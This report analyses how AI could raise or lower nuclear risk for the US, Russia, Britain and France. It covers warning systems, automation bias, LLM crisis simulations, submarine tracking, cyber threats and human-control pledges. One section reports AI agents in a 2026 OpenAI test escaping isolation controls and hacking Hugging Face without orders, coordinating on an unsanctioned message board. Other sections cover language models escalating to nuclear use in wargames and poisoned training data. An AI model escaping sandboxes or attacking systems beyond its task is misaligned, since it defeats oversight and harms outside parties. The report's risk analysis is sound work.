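# Reducing nuclear risks from artificial intelligence in the Euro-Atlantic region: confidence-building, arms control and verification

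## Which nuclear forces and agreements does AI affect?

Nuclear-armed states have begun to study or adopt artificial intelligence (AI) in and around their nuclear forces. They can try to keep this from making nuclear war more likely through their own safeguards or through agreements with rivals. The Euro-Atlantic region covers North America, Europe and Russia, roughly the area of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE). Its four nuclear powers are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France. With China, they make up the P5, the nuclear-weapon states that the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognises.

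The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) found in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that the region's nuclear-armed states are all modernising their nuclear forces while investing in military AI. Most of the treaties that limited those forces, or opened them to outside view, have already lapsed.

### The four powers and their allies

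The United States and Russia own the great majority of the world's nuclear warheads, and each can deliver them by land-based missile, submarine and bomber. Russia also has about 2,000 tactical weapons, meant for use at shorter range than strategic ones, according to Gebara's (2026) written statement to the US House of Representatives. Britain's own weapons are all on submarines. France can deliver its weapons by submarine and aircraft. Cesar Jaramillo noted in *The NPT at a Crossroads* (2026), a collection from the scientists' disarmament movement Pugwash, that France recently decided to enlarge its stockpile for the first time in decades and plans to extend parts of its deterrent posture to European allies.

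Most NATO members have no nuclear weapons but rely on those of their allies for defence, an arrangement called extended deterrence. The United States keeps some of its bombs in Europe for this purpose, and in a war some of the host countries' pilots would deliver them. Analysts usually name Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey as the hosts. Every NATO member except France sits in the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group. Allies also supply part of the warning system. Canada runs the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) jointly with the United States, and Greenland, a Danish territory, hosts a US early-warning radar. Russia has a comparable arrangement with Belarus, where, Gebara reported, it is renovating a storage site and training local crews to handle tactical weapons. Faulty warning software could therefore matter a good deal to governments that have no say over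 a launch.

### Two kinds of software

Nuclear policy experts do not always mean the same thing by AI. Saltini (2023) drew on workshops with specialists from all of the P5 for *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, and reported general confusion about what the term covers and how the effects of different branches of AI on nuclear systems would differ.

The older branch of AI is rule-based. Its programs follow rules written by developers, so an engineer can trace any output back to a rule. Such programs are fast and predictable, but they perform poorly in unforeseen situations. The United States and the Soviet Union both built them into their nuclear systems during the Cold War.

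A machine-learning program, by contrast, processes large amounts of data, adjusting its internal values until it captures the statistical patterns there, and then applies those patterns to new cases. It can recognise things for which no one wrote a rule, but even its makers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Large language models are machine-learning programs that developers train on vast bodies of text to predict what comes next. This training makes them good at summarising and drafting, but also liable to produce confident-sounding falsehoods.

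### From sensor to launch crew

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, computers and links that warn of an attack, inform leaders and carry orders to nuclear forces. The American system is the best documented. Vice Admiral Richard Correll described who is responsible for what in it in October 2025, in his replies to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*. He later took over US Strategic Command, which plans and runs nuclear operations.

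Satellites detect the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, and radars track the missile once it climbs above their horizon. US Space Command manages this network. Saltini divides early warning into three tasks: detecting a launch, passing on the warning and characterising the attack, which means estimating how many missiles are coming and what they seem to be aimed at. Rule-based software already does much of the first task. It identifies a launch, computes the trajectory and sends the result to human operators for validation, as SIPRI (2024) explained in *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*.

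Those operators, at NORAD in the American case, have to judge whether the warning is real. They check whether satellites and radars agree, because a fault in one kind of sensor is unlikely to show up in the other. Machine learning could help with this judgment. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, described software that sorts real missile tracks from false ones by an object's speed, shape and altitude. Another program might compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or look for odd patterns in the readings that point to a broken sensor. But Agahi cautioned that recognising a missile is different from recognising an attack, which depends on the political and military situation. A program trained on sensor data has no information about that situation.

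If the warning survives this check, it goes to the head of state or government. In the United States, the president consults military and civilian advisers and chooses among options that planners have already prepared. Decision-support systems gather and present information for this discussion, and may also propose courses of action or targets. A language model would fit most easily at this stage, where it could condense many reports into a page or compare the options. Saltini judged that opaque models would do far more damage here than in a task such as finding the best route for a message, because a leader needs to know what an assessment is based on.

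By law, the US chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the combatant commands, and messages may pass through the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. To issue an order, the president proves his identity with a code, and the order goes out to the forces as a short coded message. According to SIPRI's 2024 paper, rule-based automation already helps transmit such messages securely, and is also used for rapid targeting and missile guidance. Machine learning could keep the links open by routing traffic around damaged or jammed nodes, and monitor the network for intruders.

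At the end of the chain of command, a launch crew decodes the order, checks that it is authentic and carries it out. This requires more than one person to act, and no one can recall a ballistic missile after launch.

The other three powers arrange the chain differently. In Russia, the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff each have a terminal linked to the command system. The British prime minister and the French president hold the authority, and British submarines carry sealed letters with the prime minister's instructions in case an attack destroys the government.

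None of this automation is new. Saltini recounts that Washington and Moscow automated parts of early warning to give officials more time to deliberate. Both found that the systems readily raised false alarms, and concluded that people had to verify the data and make the decisions. Planners generally saw a case for automating command itself only if an attack had left no one able to exercise it.

### Launch on warning and strategic stability

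A missile fired from Russian territory takes around half an hour to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast takes much less. Detecting and assessing the attack and transmitting an order take up part of that time, leaving a president minutes to decide. The pressure is greatest under launch on warning, a posture that allows a state to fire its missiles after it detects an attack but before the attack lands. This posture appeals to states with missile silos because attackers know where the silos are and could destroy any missiles still inside. Russia's published doctrine lists reliable data on a ballistic missile attack among the conditions for nuclear use. The United States said in 2022 that it keeps the ability to launch under attack but does not rely on it. Britain and France have little need for such a posture because each normally has a submarine hidden at sea that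 could retaliate days after an attack.

That submarine is the standard example of a second-strike force, one that can survive an attack and retaliate. Strategic stability depends on such forces. SIPRI's 2025 paper defines it in the usual way, as a situation in which nuclear-armed states have no incentive to strike first. Many analysts add that none should have an incentive to build up its arsenal either. Saltini expects a government that starts to doubt its weapons would survive to lean towards launch on warning, and so to rely more on early warning, the part of NC3 in which AI may be sorting the data.

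AI affects more than nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). SIPRI's 2025 paper says AI can also raise the risk of escalation when it is used in the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons or in military systems that have no nuclear role. Submarine hunting is an example of the latter. The United States, Britain and Australia are studying how AI could speed up the processing of sonar data to track Chinese submarines, and France is also working on underwater acoustics. Methods developed to find one navy's submarines may also work on those of other navies.

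Conventional and nuclear forces also share equipment, which specialists call entanglement. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear missiles, and Russia's Iskander launcher can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. Even if an AI-assisted cyberattack on a shared satellite had a purely conventional purpose, the satellite's owner could interpret it as the start of an attack on its nuclear deterrent.

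### What is publicly known in 2026

Secrecy makes any inventory of AI in nuclear forces incomplete. Officials talk freely about AI in defence but rarely about AI in nuclear command, so the evidence ranges in strength from systems that someone in a position to know describes as in use, to plans that governments have announced, to inferences by outsiders.

There is little confirmed use of AI in US nuclear forces. Agahi wrote in November 2026 that US warning systems are semi-automated and still rely on human operators to interpret incoming data. For newer forms of AI, Scharre and Depp (2026) gave one example of continuing progress, the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). They judged in June that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work.

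American plans go further. The software Agahi described for sorting missile tracks was a Northrop Grumman project for the US Space Force, under development in 2024. In the summer of 2026 Correll, by then an admiral and head of Strategic Command, told a symposium in Omaha that the Pentagon was modernising NC3 and integrating AI and autonomous systems, as Salem reported in *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 30 No. 31*. He named these as items on a list of modernisation efforts, so his remarks don't show that the AI is going into NC3.

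The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, has a more detailed plan in its *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, a request to companies with replies due on 24 September 2026. The unit wants software that combines satellite images, radar feeds and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. New data should reach the user's display within five seconds, and preferably within two. The software must show its reasoning, attach a confidence score to its alerts and feed other machines directly. The request allows for an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop who can only step in to stop the process, or full automation.

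The Pentagon's request for AI refers only to space and missile threats, which leaves it unclear whether nuclear early warning is included. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) treated the request as a matter of missile defence, in which operators must decide within moments how to use scarce interceptors, while Agahi discussed it as part of the future of nuclear warning. American warning satellites serve both purposes, so a tool bought for missile defence could end up shaping what nuclear commanders see without anyone having decided to put AI into NC3.

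In June 2026, Daniel Boguslaw made a bolder claim in The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, warning that the injection of AI into the military is a reality "we're hurtling toward". His prediction fits poorly with Scharre and Depp's account of current priorities.

The firmest evidence on Russia concerns a delivery vehicle, the nuclear-powered, nuclear-armed underwater drone Poseidon. President Vladimir Putin said in February 2024 that its tests were nearly complete, and Gebara still listed it in April 2026 among the weapons Russia was working on as it modernised its stockpile. Poseidon is described as autonomous, a term that also covers a torpedo following a programmed route with no operator, so the description gives little information about its software. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter, an automated Soviet system for passing on launch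 orders after the leadership's death, still existed.

Beyond this, Saltini's survey found only unofficial Russian writing. In it, specialists said AI was already used to guard missile sites and patrol routes and to support day-to-day management, and some thought it could later help plan retaliation or transmit launch orders semi-automatically. According to SIPRI's 2024 paper, however, researchers at Russia's defence ministry regard the opacity and fragility of current models as a major constraint on using them in the Strategic Rocket Forces, which operate the land-based missiles.

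Britain and France have published a fair amount about military AI, nearly all of it general. In Saltini's survey, British officials expected AI to help with fusing data, detecting objects and planning, while outside experts suggested its use in early warning. French official sources did mention early warning, along with resilient communications. The British defence ministry has worked with companies on training simulations and on language models for cyber defence. France's atomic energy commission, the CEA, has joined the electronics firm Thales to build language and image models for intelligence work and faster command. Although the CEA also designs France's warheads, SIPRI describes the project as one for military intelligence and command in general, and nothing public ties it to nuclear orders.

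The public record suggests that warning, communications and targeting have long used rule-based automation, that machine learning is used at the edges of NC3, at least in the United States, and that there is heavy investment in neighbouring systems whose output may reach nuclear commanders. None of the four states has publicly confirmed that a language model advises on nuclear use. Saltini warned against treating this silence as evidence either way, because governments that debate generative AI for their armed forces seldom mention nuclear weapons.

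### Four kinds of remedy and the agreements that remain

Diplomats and analysts use several overlapping terms for what states can do about such dangers.

Nuclear risk reduction is the broadest term. It covers any step by one or more states that makes nuclear use less likely, whether or not it limits weapons. A fail-safe review, in which a government examines its own safeguards against mistaken or unauthorised use, counts as risk reduction even if rivals never learn the results. A confidence-building measure must involve a rival, because its purpose is to help the other side interpret a state's conduct correctly. For instance, the United States and Russia notify each other before testing a long-range ballistic missile so that neither mistakes the test for an attack.

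Arms control means agreed limits or bans on weapons, on their capabilities or on how states may use them. New START, for example, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping such an agreement. Under New START, each side's inspectors could visit the other's bases up to 18 times a year, but the visits stopped in 2020 with the pandemic and never resumed.

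The major arms control treaties have ended one after another, a sequence Pugwash's leaders trace from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 through the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019 to New START in February 2026. Russia has also left the two main treaties on conventional forces and observation flights in Europe. The remaining agreements are mostly commitments to share information and hold talks.

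| Agreement | What it provides or provided | State |
|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty (1987) | Ban on US and Russian ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Ended in August 2019 |
| Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (1990) | Caps on tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy arms | Russia left in November 2023; NATO parties then suspended it |
| Open Skies Treaty (1992) | Unarmed observation flights over members' territory | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021; continues among the rest |
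| New START (2010) | Caps on deployed strategic weapons, with inspections | Russia suspended its part in February 2023; expired in February 2026 |
| US–Soviet hotline (1963) | Direct link between the two capitals | No end date; no known withdrawal |
| US–Soviet accident measures agreement (1971) | Notice of nuclear accidents and of unidentified objects on warning systems | No end date; no known withdrawal |
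| French–Soviet (1976) and British–Soviet (1977) accident agreements | Notice of accidents that could lead to nuclear war | No known withdrawal |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres (1987) | Message centres in Washington and Moscow | No end date; no known withdrawal |
| Ballistic missile launch notification agreement (1988) | Advance notice of long-range missile launches | No end date; Russia said in February 2023 that it would go on observing it |
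| Vienna Document (2011 version) | Exchange of military data and notice of exercises among OSCE states | Formally in force; Russia stopped sending its data in 2023 |

The lower half of the table calls for more caution than the upper. Treaties expire or lose members on known dates, but an agreement with no end date stays valid until a party gives notice, and it can fall out of use long before that. Its legal status is therefore little guide to whether a party would still answer a message sent under it.

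All ten entries predate the current generation of AI, and none restricts the software that a party may run in its command system. The treaties covered objects that inspectors could count or cameras could photograph. The surviving channels are used to report events such as launches, accidents and exercises. A government could delegate part of its warning assessment to a machine-learning program without breaching any of the ten or having to notify anyone.

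## How could AI make nuclear war more likely, and how good is the evidence?

AI may make nuclear war more likely if a government lets it assess warnings of an attack. Using AI to track a rival's submarines or break into the rival's networks may also raise the risk, even if the software has no control over nuclear weapons. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, acknowledges that much of the debate about these dangers is still conceptual, because researchers have little data on how AI would affect a real nuclear crisis. They do have the record of a famous false alarm, several experiments with language models and, since July 2026, a case in which AI agents broke into an outside company's computers without orders.

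### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning program can report an attack that isn't happening or overlook one that is. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. The software typically gives each reading a score, and engineers choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. With a lower threshold, the program catches more attacks but also mistakes more harmless events for missiles. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that the fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike can drive a state to adopt AI more widely and quickly. They consider this especially dangerous while the systems are immature or poorly tested.

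How much to trust an alarm depends on both the quality of the detector and how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded, which statisticians call the base rate or prior. The numbers that follow are illustrative and describe no real system.

Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 hours without an attack, or about once every 14 months. Suppose also that in ordinary times an attack occurs in 1 of every million hours, or about once in 114 years. Over 100 million hours, the detector would catch 99 of 100 attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so an alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real.

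In a severe crisis, an attack might occur in one period per thousand. Over the same 100 million periods, the same detector would catch 99,000 attacks and raise about 9,990 false alarms, so an alarm would be about 91% likely to be real. For any prior p, the calculation is:

Probability that an alarm is real = 0.99p ÷ (0.99p + 0.0001(1 − p))

Better detection alone would therefore do little to make AI-assisted warning more reliable. Raising the detection rate from 99% to 99.9% leaves the chance that a peacetime alarm is real at about 1%, while cutting false alarms tenfold raises it to about 9%. If a second detector of the same quality also raised the alarm, and the two detectors' errors were unrelated, the chance would rise to about 99%.

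A second detector doesn't help if it tends to fail together with the first. Satellites and radars are unlikely to do so as long as crews compare their separate readings. If one program merged both feeds, or two programs were trained on the same data, a single flaw could produce what looks like independent confirmation.

The prior probability of an attack is a political judgment that sensors cannot provide. A leader who wrongly believes that the risk is at the crisis level would think an alarm was 91% likely to be real when the true figure is 1%. Even if the leader is right about the crisis, about one alarm in eleven would be false, which is far too high an error rate for a decision to launch.

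Figures like these would also be hard to establish for a real system. Engineers can count false alarms in peacetime, but they have no real nuclear attacks to measure the catch rate on. They have to use missile tests and simulations instead, and an enemy would presumably try to make an attack look different from both.

The best-known real case occurred on 26 September 1983. Oko, the Soviet Union's new and partly automated satellite warning system, reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later said that he had doubted the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The usual explanation is that the system misidentified sunlight reflected off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

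Relations between the superpowers were very tense that month, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, so Petrov could easily have justified thinking an attack was likely even before the warning. He drew on his idea of what a real first strike would look like, which was not in the satellite readings.

Su and colleagues cite the incident to show the danger of relying on immature systems. It is clearly limited as evidence about modern AI, because Oko did not use machine learning, much of the story comes from Petrov's recollections, and any report of an attack would still have had to pass through more senior people before a launch. One incident also can't show how often such errors happen. Zatsepina notes that publicly known close calls may be only a fraction of the total, because governments may have kept others secret.

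### Automation bias under time pressure

Petrov had reasons to distrust a new system. An officer in the 2030s might use a program that has been right for years, which would make it harder to overrule when it is wrong. This tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny is called automation bias.

When the program delivers an assessment, perhaps with a confidence score, the officer or the president doesn't have time to check it, and an opaque model gives them little to check. If they reject a correct warning, the country could lose its missiles, so accepting the assessment feels safer. SIPRI warned in its 2025 paper on escalation that opaque recommendations could bias a decision-maker towards acting. It also listed the loss of operators' own skills as a hazard. AI in conventional forces could add to the pressure by speeding up the fighting around a nuclear decision.

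In automation bias, a human still makes the decision, whereas a state that deliberately automates launch orders removes that step. The Soviet Perimeter system is the usual example of such automation. But the difference may matter little in practice if the human approves whatever appears on the screen. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* that leaders who carry out a system's proposals with minimal deliberation effectively leave it in charge. They noted that researchers had observed such over-reliance in other settings. It is reasonable to infer that nuclear crews could also over-rely on AI, but as far as the public record shows, nobody has tested this.

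Decision-support software could also reflect one country's assumptions about deterrence. Zatsepina's main example is Russia, whose concept of strategic deterrence combines military and non-military pressure and applies in peacetime as well as war. Western deterrence thinking starts from other premises. She fears that tools designed around different doctrines would misread the other side's signals even when they worked as intended. Her argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about what AI Russia uses.

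### What language models recommend in simulated crises

If leaders do rely on software, the quality of its advice matters. There have been too few nuclear crises to provide much training data for a specialised model, so Su and colleagues expect developers to turn towards large language models. Researchers have tested several of these models in invented crises.

Rivera and colleagues ran an early study of this kind in January 2024. Eight fictional nations, all controlled by the same language model, interacted for 14 turns. On each turn, a nation could choose from 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and a separate model described the consequences. The team tested five models in three starting scenarios and ran each combination ten times. All five models showed some escalation, often in sudden jumps, even when the game began without a conflict.

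Nuclear strikes were rare in most of the runs. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one, and strikes made up between 0.1% and 0.2% of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. But the figure was about 7% for a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. The researchers called the study a proof of concept and warned that the wording of the prompts probably affected the results. The models are now several generations old.

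Press reports on a newer simulation from King's College London said that AI had used nuclear weapons in 95% of scenarios. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes the simulation, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both players moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games, 12 of them with a deadline.

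The 95% refers to games in which at least one player reached the level of tactical nuclear use, or 20 of the 21. In the remaining game, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling, such as putting forces on alert. Payne separately reports that both sides engaged in such signalling in 95% of games, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

Even the figure for tactical use may include some games without a nuclear explosion, because the study classifies games by the level players reached on the escalation ladder, and a threat of strategic attack ranks above tactical use. In one game, Claude's stated reasoning described such a threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". Players reached strategic threats or higher in 76% of games.

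Full strategic nuclear war was much rarer. It happened three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, but a random accident built into the simulation escalated it.

The rules partly explain the results. The player who took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a player with enough territory won. With a deadline, the losing side had little reason to wait. GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in only 17% of its open-ended games but in all its games with a deadline. No model chose any of the eight options for making a concession. Payne describes the scenarios as deliberately artificial and says 21 games are too few for robust statistical confidence in every finding.

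GPT-5.2 looked far more restrained in a much larger study of eight models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) collected about 380,000 answers to 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose from five options. Every model recommended nuclear use in under 2% of its answers. Nuclear threats were more common. Threats and use together ranged from 8% of answers for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models.

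The two studies' rates differ partly because one is per choice and the other is per game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made about 32 choices per game. If each choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, about 48% of games would include nuclear use. That is still far below 95%, and the competitive rules probably account for much of the remaining difference.

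Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, changing only the order of the options. The models gave the same answer all five times for 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Averaged across the models, 31% of answers chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10% when it advised the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The study had no human answers for comparison, and its multiple-choice format did not allow models to ask for more information.

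*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (August 2026) shows that a model's response can depend heavily on how the experiment is set up. In its scenario, only one of two fictional countries has nuclear weapons, and launching them wins the game with no possibility of retaliation. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the researchers presented it as a move in an academic game. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English.

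These percentages are therefore poor estimates of how often a language model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis. The inconsistency is a more useful finding, because the same model gave different answers to the same question. If a president's staff consulted such a model twice, it could recommend a nuclear threat the first time and a conventional response the second, with no new information.

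### Tracking submarines and mobile launchers

The four powers all rely, to varying degrees, on forces that an attacker cannot find. Machine learning could make these forces easier to find by picking out a submarine's faint sound from hours of sonar recordings, or a missile truck from thousands of satellite images. SIPRI argues that greater autonomy in systems with counterforce potential, meaning those able to help destroy an opponent's nuclear weapons, may undermine confidence in second-strike forces.

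To carry out a disarming strike, an attacker would have to find nearly all of its opponent's weapons at once. If it had a 90% chance of finding each of ten hidden launchers, and each search succeeded or failed independently, it would have only about a 35% chance of finding all ten. Large forces therefore offer considerable protection even against good tracking. Britain and France are more exposed, because each may have only one missile submarine at sea. An attacker with a 90% chance of finding that submarine would have the same chance of finding the whole force on patrol.

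Tracking could increase the risk of war even without an attack. Saltini expects a worried government to move towards launch on warning, which would make false alarms more dangerous. Su and colleagues add that such a government might diversify its nuclear forces. It could take either step because it believed the tracking worked, even if it did not.

No government known to be studying AI for submarine detection has publicly shown that it can track a rival's missile submarines continuously, let alone destroy them all at once. The evidence that AI could make these submarines vulnerable is mainly research programmes and deterrence theory, but a government would probably keep a breakthrough secret.

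### Cyber operations against command systems

Entanglement means an intruder can disturb a nuclear system while pursuing another goal. AI could help attackers find weak points and work faster. Su and colleagues add that AI could give less technologically advanced states, including those without nuclear weapons, new ways to disrupt a stronger opponent's command network.

The victim of an intrusion might first notice a failed link or strange data from a sensor. The cause could be a technical fault, espionage or preparation for an attack, and the early signs may look alike. If investigators find an intruder, they still have to establish who it worked for, which can take longer than a crisis lasts. The victim would naturally suspect its main rival, though that government might have intended something limited or had nothing to do with the intrusion.

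A breach in July 2026 raised the further possibility of a cyberattack that nobody ordered. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models under reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI acknowledged that these actions conflicted with the goals of the tasks it had assigned. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been trying to pass a benchmark test and showed no malicious intent.

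Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from advanced AI, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI had asked the researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported in August.

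The breach is good evidence that AI agents can attack outside systems without orders, but it is not evidence that they can reach nuclear systems. Hugging Face is a civilian company with services on the open internet, and the agents were already taking part in a hacking exercise. The incident does complicate attribution, because a government that traced an intrusion to computers in a rival country could no longer assume that a person there had chosen the target.

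### Corrupted and fabricated information

An adversary might leave the network running but tamper with the information in it. It could corrupt a model's training data long before a crisis. Su and colleagues warn that this could skew the output of a decision-support system, and that the model's opacity could hide the damage. The system might perform normally in routine tests and fail only in the conditions the adversary had chosen. The adversary could also manipulate live inputs, for example by feeding false signals to a sensor.

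Even without interference from an adversary, a language model that summarizes intelligence reports may insert a claim that appears in none of them. SIPRI lists such hallucinations among the faults that could lead officials to misidentify a threat. If several offices use similar models, the same invented claim may appear in more than one briefing and seem to have several sources.

Fabricated material can also come from outside government. A fake video of a president announcing an attack would not change a missile-warning radar's data, but it could affect how officials interpret an ambiguous reading. In the earlier example, it would raise the prior, the probability officials assign to an attack before they see the reading. Even a forgery that officials believed for only half an hour could be dangerous if a false alarm came during that time.

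The technical weaknesses behind these scenarios are well established. Their link to nuclear use is much more speculative, because the false information would have to pass checks by other sensors, agencies and people, though these checks are weakest when time is short.

### How AI could lower the risk

Many analysts who worry about AI in nuclear systems also see benefits. Su and colleagues say that faster processing of sensor data could give leaders more time to respond. Zatsepina cites arguments from the literature that more reliable detection could prevent a repeat of past technical failures, and that better analysis could help governments understand an opponent's motives and red lines. Simulations might also prepare leaders for crises.

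She is not persuaded, because she thinks these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed procedures and mutual trust, which the nuclear powers mostly lack. This objection is strong for uses that require cooperation, such as AI-assisted diplomacy, but weaker for early warning. Russia or the United States could train a program to recognise sunlight on clouds without the other's agreement, and both would be safer with fewer false alarms. In the illustrative example, a tenfold improvement would reduce false alarms from one every 14 months to about one every 11 years.

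How governments use faster analysis determines whether leaders get more time to decide. If software cuts two minutes from the assessment of an attack, the president could have two more minutes to think. But military planners could instead shorten the whole launch procedure by two minutes, leaving the president with no extra time.

The simulated crises are also weak evidence about real leaders. Presidents live with the consequences of their decisions, and no government has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained leaders in 1962, though he says the historical record may also be too short to show how strong human restraint is. He notes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions. His results are more relevant to the advice officials might get from models, but even on that question there are few comparisons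 between models and people. Jensen and colleagues cite a US–China wargame without nuclear options in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

### Which measures fit which risks

Governments can do much on their own to reduce false alarms and automation bias. They can keep sensor channels independent, test software in unusual conditions and train crews to challenge it. They can also install firebreaks, which are barriers that stop an automated process from leading to nuclear use. Rivals can help through confidence-building measures such as launch notifications and hotlines, which help leaders judge whether an alarm is likely to be real.

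Corrupted data also calls first for national safeguards, such as recording the source of each claim in a briefing and controlling who can alter training sets. Confidence-building measures are better suited to fabricated statements, because a government can ask its rival over an authenticated channel whether a message is genuine.

Reducing the risk from submarine tracking depends more on the other side. A state whose submarines become easier to find can try to hide them better, but safeguards in its own command system cannot remove the threat. Arms control would address the source of the threat if it limited the tracking or the weapons that could exploit it.

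States can reduce the risk from cyber operations by combining the separation of nuclear networks from other systems with channels for discussing suspicious incidents and an agreement not to attack one another's nuclear command, control and communications systems. The Hugging Face breach exposes a gap in such an agreement, since a promise not to order attacks would not cover an agent that acted without orders. Governments would also have to take responsibility for controlling the agents that companies run on their territory.

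## What have the nuclear powers promised about human control?

All four Euro-Atlantic nuclear powers have publicly promised to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons. None of the promises is part of a treaty. Some cover only the decision to use a weapon, while others also cover the information leaders receive beforehand and the steps that carry out the order.

### The wording of the pledges

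In 2021 the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body, recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. Britain published a pledge in 2022, and the other three followed. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects most of these statements and describes them as a broad but loose consensus.

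| Date | Who made it | Where | Key phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | United Kingdom | Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" |
| July 2022 | France, United Kingdom, United States | Working paper for the NPT review conference | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use |
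| October 2022 | United States | Nuclear Posture Review | a human "in the loop" for "all actions critical to informing and executing" presidential decisions to start and end nuclear use |
| September 2024 | More than 60 states, including France, the United Kingdom and the United States | REAIM Blueprint for Action | Same phrase as the July 2022 working paper |
| November 2024 | United States and China | Biden–Xi meeting | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" |
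| December 2024 | US Congress | Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 | AI ought not to weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use |
| March 2025 | France | National report for the 2026 NPT conference | Refers back to the joint pledge of 2022 |
| Early 2026 | Russia | National report for the same conference | "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in the nuclear field (unofficial translation) |
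| May 2026 | United States | National report for the same conference | "a human 'in the loop' for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use |

*Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), the joint working paper by France, the United Kingdom and the United States, matters most because three governments share its wording. It never mentions AI. It describes their pledge of human control as "consistent with long-standing policy", so the pledge presumably applies to all automation, including the rule-based software that already detects launches and helps transmit orders. The three governments evidently saw no conflict between that software and their promise, so the pledge must require human involvement in critical actions without excluding machines from them. They also promised to give leaders enough time in a crisis to gather information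 and consider what to do.

Joe Biden's government included the American pledge in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main public statement of nuclear policy, and Donald Trump's government restated it in May 2026. The 2022 review is unlikely to be replaced soon, because the Pentagon's policy chief has ruled out a new one, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review*.

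The 2026 version omits the words "all actions critical to". This could make it broader, since it no longer excludes actions that someone considers uncritical, or narrower, since one human somewhere in the process might be enough to satisfy it. The change may also simply be an abbreviation. Section 1638 is law, but Congress wrote it as a statement of policy about what AI "should not" compromise.

French doctrine puts more weight on who decides. *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026) reproduces the strategic review of July 2025, which makes nuclear use the sole responsibility of the president. France has also told its European partners that it will not share the decision with them. In the national report it submitted in March 2025, France (2025) refers to the joint pledge under a heading about control over nuclear weapons and the decision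 to use them. But a president with sole authority could still depend on software for everything he knew about an attack.

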